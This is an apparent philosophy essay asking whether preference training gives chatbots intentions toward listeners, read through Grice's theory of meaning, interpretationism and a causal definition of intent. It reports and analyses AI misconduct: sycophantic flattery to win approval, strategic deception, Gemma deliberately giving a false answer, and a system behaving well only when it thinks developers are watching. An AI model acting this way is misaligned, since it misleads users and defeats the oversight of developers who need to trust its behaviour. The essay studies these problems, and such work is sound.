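# Whether preference training gives language models functional intentions to affect listeners

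## What Grice required of a speaker and what preference training does

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one small piece of text at a time, what is likely to come next. A base model has learned only to do this, from an enormous amount of existing writing. Developers turn base models into chatbots through further training, one stage of which is preference training. In this stage, people, or models standing in for them, compare possible answers, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make it more likely to give the kind of answer that was preferred.

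The philosopher Paul Grice held that to mean something is to intend to produce an effect, typically a belief, in a hearer who recognises that intention. Preference training uses readers' reactions to shape what chatbots write. Whether it also gives chatbots anything that functions as an intention towards their own readers depends on what Grice required and what the training changes.

### Grice's clauses

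Grice (1957) distinguished two senses of "mean" in *Meaning*. In the first sense, "Those spots mean measles" is false if the patient doesn't have measles. In the second, three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has miscounted. Grice wanted to explain the second sense, and in particular speaker meaning, which is what a speaker means by an utterance on a particular occasion.

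Grice first rejected a causal theory he took from the philosopher C. L. Stevenson, on which a sign has meaning if it tends to produce some attitude in an audience and tends to result from that attitude in a speaker, both because of a long process of conditioning. Grice objected that people tend to put on a tail coat when they are going to a dance, and onlookers have learned to infer this, yet putting on the coat does not mean "I am going to a dance" in the way a sentence does. Requiring the conditioning to come from the sign's use in communication makes the theory circular. A preference-trained chatbot fits the audience half of Stevenson's description rather well, since its outputs tend to produce certain reactions because of something like conditioning, but for Grice this would not settle whether the outputs mean anything.

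Grice required a speaker to intend an utterance to induce a belief and also to intend the audience to recognise that intention. His first attempt at a definition included only the first condition, which is too weak. Suppose I leave B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will think B did it. I may well succeed, but nobody would say that the handkerchief, or my leaving it there, meant that B was the murderer. My scheme depends on the detective not recognising my intention.

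It is still not enough for a speaker to want the listener to recognize the intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this, but the head would convince her whatever she thought about his purposes. Grice also required that recognizing the intention help produce the belief, and he illustrated this with two pictures. If you show Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X, he will suspect his wife just as much as if he had found the photograph by accident. If you show him a drawing of the same scene, his suspicion depends on whether he thinks you are informing him or just doodling.

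Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, who ask whether chatbots can assert anything, break the resulting analysis into three clauses. In Grice's terms they come to this:

1. The speaker intends the utterance to produce a belief in a hearer.
2. The speaker intends the hearer to recognise that intention.
3. The speaker intends this recognition to be part of why the hearer forms the belief.

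The last two clauses make up the recognition condition. An intention that satisfies all three clauses is a communicative intention. Grice extended the account from beliefs to other responses, such as a man's leaving the room when someone points at the door, but not to all responses. Suppose someone blushes helplessly whenever he recognises that a certain grunt is supposed to make him blush. Grice thought the grunt still means nothing, because the recognition has to be the hearer's reason for responding, not merely a cause of the response.

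Grice also held that only the primary intention counts towards meaning. If I tell a man something to get him to act, the action I hope for is not part of what I meant. Any belief a chatbot produces in a listener might likewise be a means to something else, such as a good rating. The rating would not be part of the meaning, even if the belief were.

Philosophers have disputed every clause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes a speaker who holds up a rose to remind someone that a woman's name is Rose. The speaker surely communicates the name, but the listener can be reminded of it by the flower without recognising the speaker's intention. Cases like this have led several philosophers in Grice's own tradition, including Stephen Schiffer and Stephen Neale, to suggest weakening or dropping clause 3. Clause 1 also faces counterexamples. A station employee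 reading out departures may not care whether any passenger believes them, and an exam candidate who writes that Waterloo was fought in 1815 is not trying to make the examiner believe it. Grice handled the exam case by changing the intended belief, so that the candidate wants the examiner to think that the candidate believes the answer. A system that fails Grice's full test may therefore still mean something, because that test is only the most demanding version of one theory.

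Grice disclaimed any wish to fill our talking life with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", though his theory can seem to require them. Explicit plans about what to convey are rare, he wrote, and they are not conclusive even when they exist. Mostly we presume that people intend what their words normally convey, and we settle doubts by looking at the context and their obvious purposes. At a fire, for example, we assume that a man who calls for a "pump" does not want a bicycle pump. Sometimes we ask the speaker afterwards, and in the hardest cases the answer is more like a decision than a memory. This leaves open what, if anything, has to be going on inside the speaker for the presumption to be correct. That gap rarely causes trouble when the speaker is a person, but it causes most of the difficulty in applying the theory to chatbots.

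### Functional intentions, weak and strong

Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, finds it too convenient to dismiss chatbots on the ground that they have no intentions. It is not obvious, he argues, that they lack "functionally equivalent states", and training after the base-model stage arguably instils implicit goals. (His own preferred test of a speaker lies elsewhere, in whether the system cares how others assess its contributions.)

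A functional intention is an internal state that plays an intention's role in producing and guiding behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. An intention picks out an outcome and causes behaviour that tends to bring it about. If circumstances change, the intention changes the behaviour to reach the same outcome in a different way.

A chatbot might flatter a writer who shows it a weak essay and asks what it thinks. The flattery could be a habit of praising whenever someone asks for feedback, or it could come from a state directed at pleasing her. If she mentions that compliments make her suspicious, the habit would still produce praise, while the state would produce a more restrained reply. But a large enough set of habits could produce the same change, so behaviour alone may not show which explanation is right, and it helps to look inside the model.

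Two claims about such a chatbot need to be kept apart:

- **The weak claim:** the model has a functional intention to produce some effect on the listener, the person it is addressing.
- **The strong claim:** it has such an intention and also meets the recognition condition, so that it aims to affect the listener partly through the listener's recognising the aim.

The person who plants the handkerchief satisfies the weak claim but not the strong one. What Williams and Bayne call the attitudes objection is that chatbots cannot form intentions at all. If it succeeds, both claims fail. Their mentalizing objection is that chatbots do not form intentions about other minds' recognition of intentions. This counts directly against the strong claim, but is compatible with chatbots having a cruder aim, such as keeping the listener happy.

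Flattery may fit Grice's account of meaning in one respect but not in another. "This is a wonderful essay" works on the writer only if she takes it as an attempt to tell her what the essay is like, so to that extent it is a candidate for full Gricean meaning. If the flatterer also aims to please her, that aim works better when she doesn't notice it, and in this respect the flatterer resembles the man with the handkerchief.

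### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already had the main parts: people picked the best of four continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the language model was then trained to produce text that the second model scored highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for chatbots. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built it from the base model GPT-3 and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

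About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, which came mostly from users of OpenAI's systems, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so some 33,000 prompts yielded a great many comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives an answer to a prompt a single numerical score. In the last stage, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers without any human looking at them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable.

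The reactions that shaped InstructGPT came from raters who had not written the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues asked the raters to infer what the user wanted, but they note that this inference could be wrong. Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time.

The reward model rests on a simple assumption about choice. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

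Equal scores give a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. A gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to every score does not change them, and a reward of 4 has no meaning on its own.

It might seem that the language model should now simply chase the highest score. The trouble is that the reward model is reliable only for text like the text the raters compared, and a model that chases the score without restraint can wander off into text where the score is wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective, training should maximise

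expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. It is zero when nothing has changed. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes change.

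This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Fix a prompt. Write p₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y, p(y) for the new model's, and r(y) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p₀(y)].

Divide by β and flip the sign, and the task becomes to minimise

Σ p(y) { log[p(y) / p₀(y)] − r(y)/β }.

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the expression in braces equals log[p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]. The denominator is nearly a probability distribution over answers, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

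p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

The quantity to minimise is now KL(p ‖ p\*) − log Z. Z does not depend on the new model, and a divergence is smallest, at zero, only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible new model is p\*. It gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

Rafailov and colleagues credit earlier work with the result that rewards determine the best model. They showed that it can be inverted, so that a model and its starting point determine the rewards, up to a constant for each prompt. Developers can therefore train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the same equation as the key idea of the whole family of methods. Real training only approximates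 the optimum, because the derivation allows any distribution, while a network has to serve all prompts with one set of parameters.

### The weak essay, in numbers

In the writer example, suppose for illustration that only two answers are possible, one candid and one flattering, and that raters shown both prefer the flattering one 73% of the time. The reward gap is then 1, so we can set the reward for candour at 0 and for flattery at 1. Suppose also that the starting model flatters 40% of the time and that β is 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarising posts (their default elsewhere was 0.1).

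The multiplier is exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, for flattery and exp(0), or 1, for candour. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these gives 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96 for flattery and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for candour. Dividing 2.96 by the total, 3.56, gives about 0.83, so training has raised the probability of flattery from 40% to about 83%.

The penalty explains why it stops there:

| How often the model flatters | Expected reward | Penalty (β × KL) | Total |
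|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no change) | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 73% (as often as raters prefer it) | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 83% (the optimum) | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The trained model flatters more often than raters favour flattery, even though it started out leaning towards candour. This happens because training multiplies the starting odds of flattery by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. A split of 73 to 27 is odds of about 2.7 to 1, and with β at 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the starting odds are multiplied by about 7.4. At β = 1 the model would flatter 64% of the time. At β = 0.1 it would flatter more than 99.99% of the time, even though more than a quarter of the raters' choices went against flattery.

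The scene is plausible, though whether real raters lean towards flattery is an empirical question. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, and it called the first one "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text.

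### Who does the grading now

InstructGPT's raters were people, but since then the grader, meaning whatever scores an answer, has often been something else. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version September 2026), Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes imitating good answers and training on problems with checkable solutions.

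Preference training began using AI graders early. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced and still uses for its Claude models, a language model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers. Its choices replace a person's in the preference data. The later steps and the formula for the optimum stay the same.

Checkable rewards are a bigger departure. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the answer with the known solution and give a positive reward if they match and nothing otherwise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the RLHF objective with the reward model replaced by a correctness check. According to Lambert, most of the current innovation is in this kind of training. The reward involves no audience, since nobody has to like the answer or even read it. A current chatbot's training therefore derives partly from readers' reactions and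 partly from sources unrelated to readers, so an argument from "it trained on what people liked" to "it aims at people" covers only part of that training.

Rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt or type of task, fall between the two. An AI judge marks an answer on each criterion and combines the marks into one score. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant kinds of feedback for tasks with no automatic check. Rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

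Developers use more than one of these. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all suggest that rubric-like criteria were used somewhere in training or data preparation. DeepSeek-V4 also uses a generative reward model, a language model that acts as judge, for tasks that are hard to verify. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds rubrics, generative judges and programmatic checks in recent large-scale training. But the survey notes that companies often document these practices only in part, so outsiders mostly have to guess how much human judgement remains in any given commercial model.

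Feedback on the weak essay still has to be judged. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which trains models to comment on essays, argues that no single right-or-wrong rule can determine the quality of feedback. The remaining options are human preferences, which the paper describes as highly subjective and open to gaming, or an AI judge using a rubric. In both cases a person or a model reads the feedback and evaluates it, and the arithmetic above applies with a different source for r.

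### What the score attaches to

Written in full, the reward is r(x, y), where x is the text of the prompt and y is the text of the answer. The formula has no term for what the writer believes about her essay before or after she reads the answer. If she sees through the praise and concludes that the essay is poor, the reward for flattery is still 1.

The raters' beliefs are also missing from the data, although they helped to produce it. One rater may choose the flattering answer because it is pleasant to read, another because he guesses that the writer would be pleased, and a third because it is better laid out. Each choice produces the same record, that the rater preferred one text to the other, so the optimum is 83% whichever reason was typical.

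Rubrics can explicitly mention effects on the reader. Lambert reproduces one for a request to a museum curator, and its criteria include language that "stimulates curiosity and critical thinking". Grice would have recognised this as the sort of effect on a mind that a speaker might aim at. But the judge scores this criterion by inspecting the answer, without checking whether anyone became curious.

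The writer's state of mind can affect the reward only through the prompt, x. If she mentions that she is nervous, or that she wants the truth before a deadline, those words are part of x, and the reward can differ accordingly. A network that inferred her beliefs and likely reaction from those words might then predict the rewarded answer better than one that did not. The derivation allows this inference but does not require it, because it specifies only how probable each answer should be, not how the network produces those probabilities. Stone and Stojnić, however, count the fact that rewards attach to texts as a reason to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions at all.

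## The view that a model has the intentions that explain its behaviour

Some philosophers think a system has an intention if attributing that intention to it explains its behaviour well, whatever happens inside it. On their view, it matters less than it seems to that the training formula doesn't specify what happens inside a chatbot when it flatters the writer.

### Three ways of predicting a system

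The best-known version of the view belongs to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. Frankish (2024) explains them and applies them to chatbots in *What are large language models doing?*. From the physical stance, you work out the thing's next state from the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume it will do what its designers, or evolution, built it to do. From the intentional stance, you work out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs, then predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, you expect a dehydrated animal that can see a pool to go to it, unless the animal also believes a predator is there.

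To predict a chess computer's next move, you ask whether it wants your bishop and whether it thinks you will trade your queen. People don't calculate the currents in its circuits, and knowing that its designers built it to play chess doesn't help much. Dennett thought that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. He described a true believer as "a system whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy".

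Interpretationism is the general view that, as Lederman and Mahowald put it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power (whether it makes predictions in many circumstances that we can specify independently) and its tractability (whether the predictions are easy to derive). "The apple wants to fall" is tractable but has no power, because we can only tell when an apple wants to fall by watching whether it falls. "My friend wants coffee" has more power, because it predicts that she will buy a cup this morning, turn down a fifth cup, and perhaps want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would explain her behaviour more accurately, but its predictions would be too hard to derive.

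An interpreter can also be wrong. Someone who chatted for an hour with ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, might become convinced that it had intentions. Lederman and Mahowald would call this a mistake, because treating ELIZA as a lookup table predicts more of its behaviour, including its blunders. On this view, whether a system has intentions depends on how well they explain its behaviour, not on how the conversation felt.

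Interpretationism does not require a functional intention, which is an internal state, for a system to have an intention. Frankish grants that any stable pattern of behaviour has some basis inside the system, but the view does not specify what that basis is. An interpretationist could therefore conclude from the chatbot's behaviour that it intends to please the writer, without settling whether a single state or a great many habits together produce that behaviour.

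### What language models seem to believe and want

If you tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and then ask about Lu, Lederman and Mahowald expect it to answer that Lu does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation that cites the training data, the prediction objective and the network's weights would be correct but useless for predicting that answer. The explanation that the model believes Lu is a French history professor is easy to use and mostly right. Occasional nonsense from the model doesn't refute it, since people also shiver, misspeak and invent memories, and we explain those things without mentioning what they want. On this view, a model could have many beliefs even if it sometimes contradicted itself, but not if it contradicted itself about everything.

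Frankish tried this out on an early version of ChatGPT by asking about the novelist Honoré de Balzac's wedding. It answered that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine (on another trial it said Paris), that he was not in Rome that day, and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. It also said that someone called Sally, who wanted to see where her favourite author, Balzac, got married, should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks you could have predicted these answers only by crediting the model with a belief about where the wedding was. The forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out that researchers talk about models this way all the time, and says they are right to.

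Beliefs are the easy part, though. An intention also needs something that the model is trying to bring about.

Lederman and Mahowald count cases in which a language model invents a name for someone as some evidence that such models have intentions, at least in the interpretationist's sense. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for the person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, became paranoid, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. These facts plainly describe Robespierre. If nobody had ever called him "Marion Starlight", the name cannot have inherited its reference from the training text, and on a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone by it.

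Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that human feedback is critical to the meaningfulness of a model's text because it aligns the model with human goals. Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without RLHF also produce text that seems meaningful, and they conjecture that such models could manage the naming task too. If they are right, preference training isn't what makes a chatbot's text meaningful or makes the names in it refer. But it might still add the intention to make a reader believe something. A base model might intend to refer to Robespierre without intending to make a reader believe anything about him.

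Frankish finds it implausible to credit chatbots with communicative desires, but also implausible to deny that they have them. We predict chatbots well by treating them as speakers, and speakers normally want to inform, advise or comfort somebody. Yet Dennett's method attributes to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and Frankish cannot see what need a chatbot would meet by informing anyone, since it has no body to sustain, no offspring and no friends to keep.

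He avoids this problem by denying them. In his view, a chatbot wants only to play what he calls the chat game, just as a chess computer wants only to play chess. The game's one player receives text and must give a reply that would be cooperative in a human conversation, meaning one that is informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He suggests that RLHF makes a model better at this game. He calls chatbots "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt" because he thinks they have a great many beliefs but only one goal.

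If Frankish is right, even the weak claim fails, because the chatbot has no aim that concerns its listener. But a player who flatters someone by calling a weak essay wonderful breaks the chat game's rule about truthfulness. Frankish admits that chatbots often break this rule, but if they tend to break it by saying what the listener would like to hear, the desire to play the chat game will not predict that pattern. An interpreter would have to add a desire to please, or rewrite the rules so that a good move is whatever raters tend to prefer.

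Frankish also argues that we are justified in attributing richer desires to people because what they say fits with everything else they do, whereas a chatbot only writes. This was a fair description of the chatbots he was testing, but Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) discusses coding agents that break a task into parts, edit files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent has beliefs about the code, wants to satisfy the user and intends to carry out its current plan.

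Goldstein and Levinstein still call the evidence inconclusive. They point out that the user sets the agent's goals and that each session starts afresh. The agent's apparent goals may also be a patchwork, since pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all influence its behaviour. The point about users seems weak, because an employee who takes on a goal at her boss's request does have the goal. The patchwork objection is harder to dismiss, because the habit explanation of flattery would also predict a patchwork of tendencies.

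### A causal definition

Habitual flattery and flattery aimed at changing a listener's beliefs can both explain the same conversation, so a sharper test than "the best explanation" would help. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes one. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing it would make some other action just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would.

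The exact definition needs a few terms. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. A setting is one complete way in which everything left to chance could turn out. Utility measures how good the result is for the agent. The causal picture behind the calculation is the agent's own, mistakes included. An agent that follows a policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables O in a setting e if three conditions hold:

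1. There is a set of variables Y that contains all of O, and for each variable in Y there is a set of settings. The setting e belongs to the set for every variable in O.
2. Among the policies the agent could have followed instead, there is a policy π′ such that EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ with Y fixed). EU(π) is the expected total utility of following π. EU(π′ with Y fixed) is the expected total utility of following π′ if each variable in Y, within its own set of settings, took the value it would have had under π.
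3. Y and the sets of settings are minimal, so condition 2 fails if any of them shrinks.

Condition 2 is the main part of the definition. It uses the larger set Y to handle mixed motives. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and none of these alone would have been enough to make her give. She intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but the minimality condition excludes that from what she intended.

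Steps towards a goal also count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it could skip that step if the beans were already there. This matters for flattery because a chatbot might intend the writer to believe its praise only as a means to her approval.

### The weak essay, with a belief in the middle

Suppose the chatbot's utility is the probability that the writer approves of its answer. Flattery makes her believe that the essay is strong with probability 0.9, and candour with probability 0.3. She approves with probability 0.8 if she believes it and 0.4 if she doesn't. Expected approval is then

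flattery: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76
candour: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

and the chatbot flatters her. To find out whether it intended her to believe the praise, assume that candour convinces only writers whom flattery would also have convinced. Out of 100 writers, 30 will think the essay strong either way, 60 will think so only if the chatbot flatters them, and 10 will not think so whatever it says. Now guarantee the belief wherever flattery would have produced it, and let the chatbot be candid. Ninety writers believe the essay is strong, and expected approval is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. Candour has become just as good as flattery, so the chatbot intended the belief.

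Strictly, the model intended the belief only in the 60. Guaranteeing it in the 30 changes nothing, since candour also convinces them, so the minimality condition leaves them out. Ward and colleagues describe a similar case in which a recommendation algorithm shows addictive videos to increase viewing time. If a user falls asleep with the app running, viewing time still increases, but the algorithm did not intend to increase it that way, because the same would have happened with any video.

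Suppose instead that approval depends on the words alone, so that writers approve of 76% of flattering answers and 52% of candid ones, whatever they end up believing. Flattery still convinces them as often as before. But if we guarantee the belief and let the chatbot be candid, approval stays at 52%, below the 76% for flattery, so condition 2 fails. Guaranteeing both the belief and the approval would make candour as good as flattery, but guaranteeing the approval would be enough by itself, so minimality excludes the belief. The chatbot therefore intended to win approval, and the writer's false impression of her essay was a side effect, like Alice's car.

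Counting flattering answers and approvals would not distinguish the two versions. Surveying the writers as well could show whether their approval depends on what they believe. It still would not show what the chatbot intends, because the definition depends on the chatbot's own picture of its readers, which might be wrong.

The verdict also applies only to the weak claim. To assess the strong claim, we would have to add a variable for whether the writer recognises the chatbot's aim, and ask whether guaranteeing that recognition would also make a difference.

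### Trying the test on GPT-4

A language model's representation of cause and effect is hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is fixed in the world. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that would respond optimally to any such change, given an assumption about what it does when two policies are equally good. Such ties do occur. Once the belief is guaranteed, flattery and candour both score 0.76, so a chatbot could carry on flattering without lowering its score. A practical test would have to give flattery a small penalty.

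The behavioural version works well on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Researchers trained some agents only on levels with the coin at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of such an agent, it kept running to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running. Agents trained with coins in many places changed course for the coin, so they intended to get it.

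Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by fixing outcomes with a sentence added to the conversation. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew one. On the behavioural definition, this is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical attention. But the right advice differs between the two situations, so a model that had merely learned which advice goes with which situation would also change its answer.

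Another test is more convincing because it includes a control. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed. If the user suggested an apple, it kept steering towards a tropical fruit that monkeys love. In another version, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then changed its approach once the user had said it. So GPT-4 can pursue an effect on a listener's behaviour throughout a conversation when told to. These demonstrations used single exchanges, and they don't show how often GPT-4 does this or whether it does so unprompted.

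Applying the definition mechanically gives the wrong result in one case. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". By the definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4, since it stopped helping once the user said he already knew.

Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it. It would then resemble a man who, on his way to kill his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Or GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the word "C-4" led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. In that case, it may have intended to instruct the user after all. Under either interpretation, the added sentence fixed an outcome but also changed what GPT-4 understood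 or how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness.

### Thermostats and shifting prompts

A thermostat passes the behavioural test because it switches the heating on when the room is cold, but leaves it off if the sun warms the room instead. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. Dennett was also willing to treat the thermostat as a simple intentional system, although his rule was to take the intentional stance only where the other stances don't predict as well. Anyone who knows what a thermostat is for can predict its behaviour without the intentional stance.

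He did limit what a thermostat can have beliefs about. It cannot tell rooms and boilers from other things, so it doesn't believe that the room is too hot. In Frankish's paraphrase, it believes only that "the something is too something". A candle held under the sensor will turn the heating off even in a freezing room.

The fact that thermostats qualify as having intentions therefore does little to support the case for the chatbot, because the weak claim is about an aim directed at the listener. A chatbot that flatters might be steering towards the listener's belief, towards a pleased reply, or towards text of the kind that raters used to like. If its behaviour never separates these aims, we should attribute only the thinnest one, under Dennett's rule against attributing richer contents than prediction requires. Finding out which aim it has takes the equivalent of the candle, a situation in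 which the listener's belief differs from what the usual signs of it suggest.

The beliefs and desires we attribute to a language model change when the prompt changes, which is a problem we don't have with thermostats. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two helps you infer the third. We can more or less assume we know an animal's desires, because most animals want to feed, flee, fight or mate. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its desires and its beliefs.

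Smith and colleagues give examples in which it is hard to tell whether a model is acting a part or saying what it believes. One widely used honesty test casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also wrote that it had snapped to attention, "posture ramrod straight", as if it were writing a thriller. After prompts from this test, telling the model that it could stop roleplaying almost always led it to call itself Gemini again. When the prompt said that it was Qwen, a rival model, the researchers found it very difficult to convince it otherwise. Asking it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that some prompts get a model to act a part, while others change what it believes.

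Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. One is that each session produces a new agent, so the agent that plays chess with you on Tuesday is not the one that wrote you a poem on Monday. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the changing behaviour, and that the model doesn't always say what it believes.

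The new-agent reply is enough to answer the question about listeners, because an intention to please a user need not outlast the conversation. A guest's intention to flatter his host can likewise end with the dinner. The stable-goal reply is riskier, because almost anything a chatbot writes could count as an attempt to please somebody. The explanation is therefore as empty as saying that an apple falls because it wants to, unless we can say in advance what would please the user.

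Neither reply helps when a test prompt changes more than the belief it is meant to change. To test the chatbot on the essay, we might have the writer say that she is already certain it is strong. The chatbot might then treat her belief as settled, but it might also take her to be vain or to want an argument, and any of these could make it candid. Researchers can make some explanations less likely by varying the wording and adding controls like the apple, but no single change of answer identifies the intention. The same caution applies to experiments that change a model's beliefs about its grader.

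### Deceiving with and without intent

If the essay really is weak, whether the chatbot deceives the writer depends on the definition of deception. If deception requires only a systematic tendency to produce false beliefs, the chatbot is deceptive in both versions of the example, since flattery misleads 90% of writers. A stick insect is deceptive too, because its body regularly fools predators. Smith and colleagues reserve the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. A chatbot that cares only about the words doesn't make such an attempt. Neither does a chatbot that admires the essay, because it isn't trying to make the writer believe anything it takes to be false.

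Some definitions fall in between. According to Ward and colleagues, lying traditionally includes an intention to deceive. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and others left intention out when they studied lies by language models because, they said, nobody had clearly defined it for such systems. Smith and colleagues consider looking instead for known falsehoods, where the model believes one thing and states the opposite. This category is broader than deception because it includes falsehoods the model openly admits to, which somebody trying to deceive would hide. In one experiment, researchers told Google's Gemma 3 model that a correct answer to a question about viruses would help the user make a bioweapon, and asked it to reply with a single letter. The model often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan.

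| Case | Tends to produce false beliefs | States a known falsehood | Attempts to cause a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick insect | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot overrates the essay and praises it | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot knows the essay is weak, flatters for approval of the words | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chatbot knows the essay is weak, flatters so that the writer will believe it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
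| Gemma gives a wrong letter and explains why | Hardly | Yes | No |

The differences between the chatbots in the table matter to whoever has to fix the chatbot, but hardly matter to a writer who is about to send a weak essay to an agent. Developers can measure the tendency to mislead by asking writers what they now believe, without any theory of what the chatbot wants. Smith and colleagues set sycophancy aside for roughly this reason, since it shows up in behaviour and developers can measure it and adjust the training. But a system that is attempting to mislead people may switch to another method when one stops working, and it may behave well while it thinks developers are watching.

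Distinguishing an attempt to mislead from a trained reaction is hard, even with animals. A dog that whines at the door and then runs out to play has misled its owner, but it may have learned only that whining opens doors. Smith and colleagues suggest watching how the dog behaves when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, that suggests conditioning. They similarly argue that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to get Alice to believe anything.

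### Checking behaviour against what is inside

When a model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, researchers can look for the beliefs inside the model and use them to interpret its actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this in a setting much simpler than a conversation, where a language model has to navigate a two-dimensional grid with obstacles to reach a goal square.

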